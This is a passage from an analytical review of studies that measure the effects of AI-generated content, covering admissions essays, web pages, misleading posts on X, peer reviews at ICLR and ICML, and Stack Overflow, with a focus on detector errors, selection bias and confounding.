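Adjustment removes four fifths of the raw gap. The remaining gap is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain it if they mattered a quarter as much as all the measured ones combined. The penalty is larger in the last row because the AI essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty.

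The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty for using AI had to come from a reader who suspected it. In an experiment, five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays, half of them flagged by GPTZero, for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. Given one flagged and one unflagged essay, the officers would rate the flagged one as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. Each additional point of suspicion on their six-point scale was associated with a quality rating 0.12 points lower, after adjusting for a separate quality score. Once the regression included the officers' suspicion, GPTZero's flag made no detectable difference to the quality rating (0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.10).

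Applicants who rewrite a chatbot's draft, or give it samples of their own writing to imitate, probably get past both detection software and readers. The essays that GPTZero missed would then carry little penalty, and the 1.5-point estimate would apply only to recognisable AI writing. If GPTZero caught half of the AI essays and readers suspected none of the rest, the average penalty across all AI essays would be 0.75 points. Isley and colleagues also say that their estimate may reflect "detectable AI usage rather than AI usage at large". Their experiment can't test this because it treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct, so it counted any missed essay as human.

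If readers did notice the missed essays, the estimated size of the penalty would also be wrong. For an applicant who used AI for four essays, two of them flagged by GPTZero, the regression would attribute four penalties to two essays, doubling the estimated penalty per essay. Applicants whose AI essays all went unflagged would shrink the estimate by lowering the comparison group's admission rate. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When the team replaced the number of flagged essays with a yes-or-no variable, the penalty was 3.6 points with GPTZero and 6.0 with Pangram.

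They measured the change in essay quality without classifying any essay as AI-written or human-written. They had a language model grade every essay on seven dimensions, weighted the grades to match the officers' ratings, and compared the averages before and after ChatGPT's release. Quality rose sharply, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025 the gains in these three were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Detector errors can't distort this comparison because the averages include every essay, whether or not a detector flags it.

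The comparison assumes that nothing else changed. The improvement remained after adjusting for applicants' records, and the grades for grammar, style and clarity had been flat before ChatGPT. But the grades for leadership, commitment to public service and answering the prompt had already started to rise, so AI is a less convincing explanation for those gains. The grader is also a language model, which may grade AI prose more highly. This matters less for the grammar grade, which depends on the number and severity of errors.

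### Tone and variety on the web

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the spread of AI text had changed the web as a whole. They used 33 monthly samples of newly archived English pages, starting in August 2022. For each month they averaged the pages' Pangram AI scores, then correlated the monthly averages with six features of the same pages.

| Feature | Measured by | Correlation with the AI score |
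|---|---|---|
| Similar content | Closeness of the pages' text embeddings | 0.47 |
| Positive tone | Share of pages that a sentiment model classed as positive | 0.56 |
| Factual errors | Share of claims that human checkers refuted | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Similar style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (not significant) |
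| Repetitiveness | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 (not significant) |

Two unrelated series will correlate if both drift over time. If time is their only connection, then:

correlation of AI score and feature = correlation of AI score and time × correlation of feature and time

The AI share climbed from about zero to 35% over the period, so its correlation with time might be 0.95. A feature that correlated with time at 0.5, and had no other connection to AI, would then correlate with the AI score at 0.475, almost exactly the result for similar content. Many things could change that much in three years, including the mix of shops, blogs and news sites that the archive saves. Dolezal and colleagues describe no adjustment for time trends. Correlating month-to-month changes would be a stricter test, as would comparing types of site that took up AI at different speeds.

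They also compared the pages directly. Pages that Pangram classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another than the other pages were, and had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34. If flagged pages had replaced pages like the others, a rise in the AI share from 0% to 35% would have raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.47. The trend in tone is in the direction expected from this difference.

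The difference between the pages depends on which ones the detector flags. The main problem could be missed AI pages. It is probably not false positives, since the commercial detector Pangram flagged almost no old web pages in Visokay and colleagues' test. If Pangram most easily recognises bland, cheerful AI text, it will miss more varied and less upbeat AI pages, making AI text look more uniform than it is. The team's own tests used 20 AI and 20 human texts for each range of lengths. Finding no errors in 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

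The null results are weak evidence that AI text is harmless. For factual accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five articles, so the study covers at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. A monthly error rate from eight articles is mostly chance, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Even if the months were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.19 would run from about −0.5 to 0.15. The interval for similar style runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so it includes the 0.47 found for similar content. Dolezal and colleagues contrast their accuracy result with a survey in which 75% of respondents leaned towards agreeing that AI content exposes them to more falsehoods, but the fact-checking sample is too small to show that those respondents are wrong.

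### Misinformation on X

X lets users write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading, and shows a note publicly once raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to read the notes, and counted a post as AI content if at least one note described it as AI-generated. They found 6,024 AI posts, 7.3% of the total.

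The AI posts got 16.9% more reposts, 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more impressions than the other misleading posts. After adjustment for topic, attached media, account and other features, the differences were 15.9%, 19.3% and 12.3%. Those features include how believable and harmful each post seemed, which AI may affect, so the adjusted figures leave out any effect AI has through them.

Errors in reading the notes probably matter little. False positives should be rare, because a note has to convince people who usually disagree. Misses are more common, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of notes on AI images don't explicitly mention AI. If the approach missed 40% of the AI posts in the collection, about 4,000 AI posts would be among the 76,000 supposedly human ones, or about 5% of that group. If those posts spread like other AI posts, they would shrink the estimated difference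 only slightly.

A bigger problem is how posts get into the collection. Someone has to notice a post, write a note and convince the raters, all of which is more likely when many people see the post. AI fakes may need more viewers than miscaptioned photographs before somebody recognises them. Suppose that half of all misleading posts get 10,000 views and half get 100,000, whether or not they are AI content. If 10% of the non-AI posts with 10,000 views and 20% of those with 100,000 receive a helpful note, the non-AI posts in the data average 70,000 views. If the shares for AI posts are 4% and 16%, the AI posts in the data average 82,000. AI posts would appear to get 17% more views, although AI made no difference to views.

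Some evidence supports this mechanism. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images on X received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. The bias could also go the other way if the most convincing fakes spread widely and never get a note. Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that some AI posts go undetected, which may bias their data towards visible or controversial cases.

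Chrysidis and colleagues also studied virality, counting a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the posts in their collection, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common. They included posts whose notes had not won the raters' approval, so these results don't depend entirely on that approval. But both teams relied on Community Notes and on the same model, Gemma 3, to classify posts, so their studies could share the same gaps.

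Both studies therefore support the claim that, among misleading posts that X users caught, those recognised as AI drew more engagement than the rest. They don't show how far unrecognised AI posts spread, and can't show whether AI made a given post more popular than a human-made version would have been.

### AI-assisted peer reviews

Peer review offers a better comparison, because several people judge the same paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews and scores, even for rejected papers. Researchers can compare a review that a detector flagged with an unflagged review of the same paper, which controls for differences between papers.

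Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used GPTZero to flag likely AI-assisted peer reviews at ICLR 2024. Flagged reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher than unflagged ones on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). The team also matched papers that had one flagged review with similar papers that had none, requiring their other review scores to be identical. Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and borderline papers were 4.9 points more likely.

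The team subtracted GPTZero's false positives from its estimate of how many reviews were AI-assisted, but the effect estimates use the uncorrected flags. Random errors would make the 0.14 estimate too small. The comparison also does not remove differences between reviewers. Those who use a chatbot for part of a review may be busier, less experienced or more lenient than their colleagues, and might have given higher scores without it.

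*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows how much it matters to compare reviews of the same paper. The study counted a text as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model wrote more than 15% of it. At first, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, scoring them 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, but scoring the remaining papers only 0.25 points higher. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced the gap between these two differences from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers, whether or not those papers were AI-assisted, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

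Word frequencies are a crude way to classify single reviews, so some of the labels must be wrong. But Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews from scratch, so the origin of those is certain. Those reviews gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7. At ICLR 2025, their scores for papers without detected AI assistance were 1.6 points higher than those of human reviewers. For real AI-assisted reviews of such papers, the difference was 0.24 points. The effect evidently depends a great deal on how much of the judgement people leave to the model, which is hard to infer from a flag.

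Detectors also disagree about how to classify reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as AI-refined, while the paper's own detector classified 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. An "effect of AI-generated reviews" could refer to the reviews that either detector labels AI-generated.

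*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) makes the most careful use of a detector in this field. Gusev extracted the problems that each peer review raised and measured how many of them a second review of the same paper repeated. At ICLR, two reviews flagged by the detector MELD overlapped by 3.0 percentage points more than two unflagged ones in 2024–2025, and by 4.5 points more in 2026–2027. Gusev set the threshold so that MELD flagged only 0.1% of reviews from before 2023. It caught all of 5,000 generated reviews, but only 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished.

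Gusev then checked whether the detector's errors could explain the gap. MELD might give higher scores to the style of reviewers who raise common objections, with or without AI, so Gusev flagged the 45% of reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest scores and repeated the comparison. Two high-scoring reviews overlapped less than two low-scoring ones in 2020 (by 3.3 points) and in the next two years (by 1.2 points), and about equally in 2023. The style that MELD responds to therefore did not create extra overlap before ChatGPT. Gusev also tested whether reviews in the same AI style are easier to match. Having a model polish or rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by only 0.5 to 0.9 points.

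Missed AI reviews would make the gap look smaller than it is, since they add AI-influenced criticism to the unflagged group. They may also explain part of the rise in overlap between unflagged ICLR reviews, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027, which could mean that people are using AI in ways that leave no trace in the text. Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the gap, because reviewers who use it may differ in other ways. Still, the gap is the only detector-based result here for which the obvious errors have been tested and found too small to explain it.

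*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines whether AI reviews carry less information than human ones. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review at ICLR 2026, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Area chairs, who recommend decisions, can read the reviews and may discount those that sound like a chatbot. As with the admissions essays, part of this gap may come from AI writing that people recognise.

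### Studies of access to AI

Some researchers avoid labels by using a release date, a ban or random assignment to compare groups with different access to AI. A missed label then can't put anyone in the wrong group, but these studies estimate the effect of having AI available rather than the effect of AI content itself.

The best-known example is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the site's weekly posts with the change on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT seemed a weaker substitute. The difference in the logarithm of weekly posts was −0.17, a fall of 1 − e^(−0.17) = 15.6% relative to the comparison platforms. If those platforms also lost posts to ChatGPT, the true fall was larger. *Programming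 Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later figure from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of a 25% fall within six months.

This fall would have happened even if nobody had posted an AI answer on Stack Overflow, because people who got their answer from ChatGPT had no reason to ask there. The study therefore gives good evidence that chatbots displaced a public forum, but no evidence about what AI answers do to a forum's readers. A study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, summarised in *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024), has the same limitation. It compared Italian developers with those in France and Austria and found that the ban made new software releases less likely, but it doesn't show how much AI code those releases contained.

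Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the organisers of the ICML 2026 conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

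These results are consistent with the higher scores that Russo Latona and colleagues found in flagged reviews, because the policies changed people's behaviour only partly. Pangram classed 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written and 37.0% of those under the permissive policy, a difference of 15.2 points. If each additional AI-assisted review scored a paper 0.14 points higher, the average would rise by 0.14 × 15.2% = 0.02 points, too little to notice. The near-zero result is good evidence that this change of policy hardly affects decisions, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an AI-written review, which neither policy allowed.

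Researchers can sometimes turn an effect of access into an effect of content by dividing it by the change in the share of AI content:

effect per AI item = change in the average outcome / change in the AI share

Suppose that viewers on the invented platform shared every post 20% of the time before AI tools existed. AI posts then replaced 10% of the posts and were shared 30% of the time, which raised the platform's average to 21%. Dividing the 1-point rise by 10% gives the correct effect of 10 points. Selective misses in labelling don't affect the 1-point rise, because the average covers all posts. If viewers share the caught AI posts 28% of the time and the missed ones 33%, the platform's average is still 21%, but comparing labelled with unlabelled posts would give an effect of 6.4 points.

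Dividing by the share of AI content brings the labelling errors back into the estimate. With the labelled share of 6.9%, the result would be 14.5 points. In the ICML trial, the result depends heavily on how AI use is measured. Dividing the 0.08-point gain in review quality by the 15.2-point difference Pangram detected gives 0.53 points per AI-assisted review. But in a survey after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and dividing by that 69-point difference gives 0.12. Pangram missed any use that left no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain the paper, while some survey respondents may have hidden forbidden use.

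The division also assumes that access affects the outcome only through AI items, an assumption that can fail badly. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions on Stack Overflow fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% about three years later, and that the average question became harder. A researcher who attributed the increase in difficulty to AI-written questions would actually be measuring the effect of people no longer asking easy ones.
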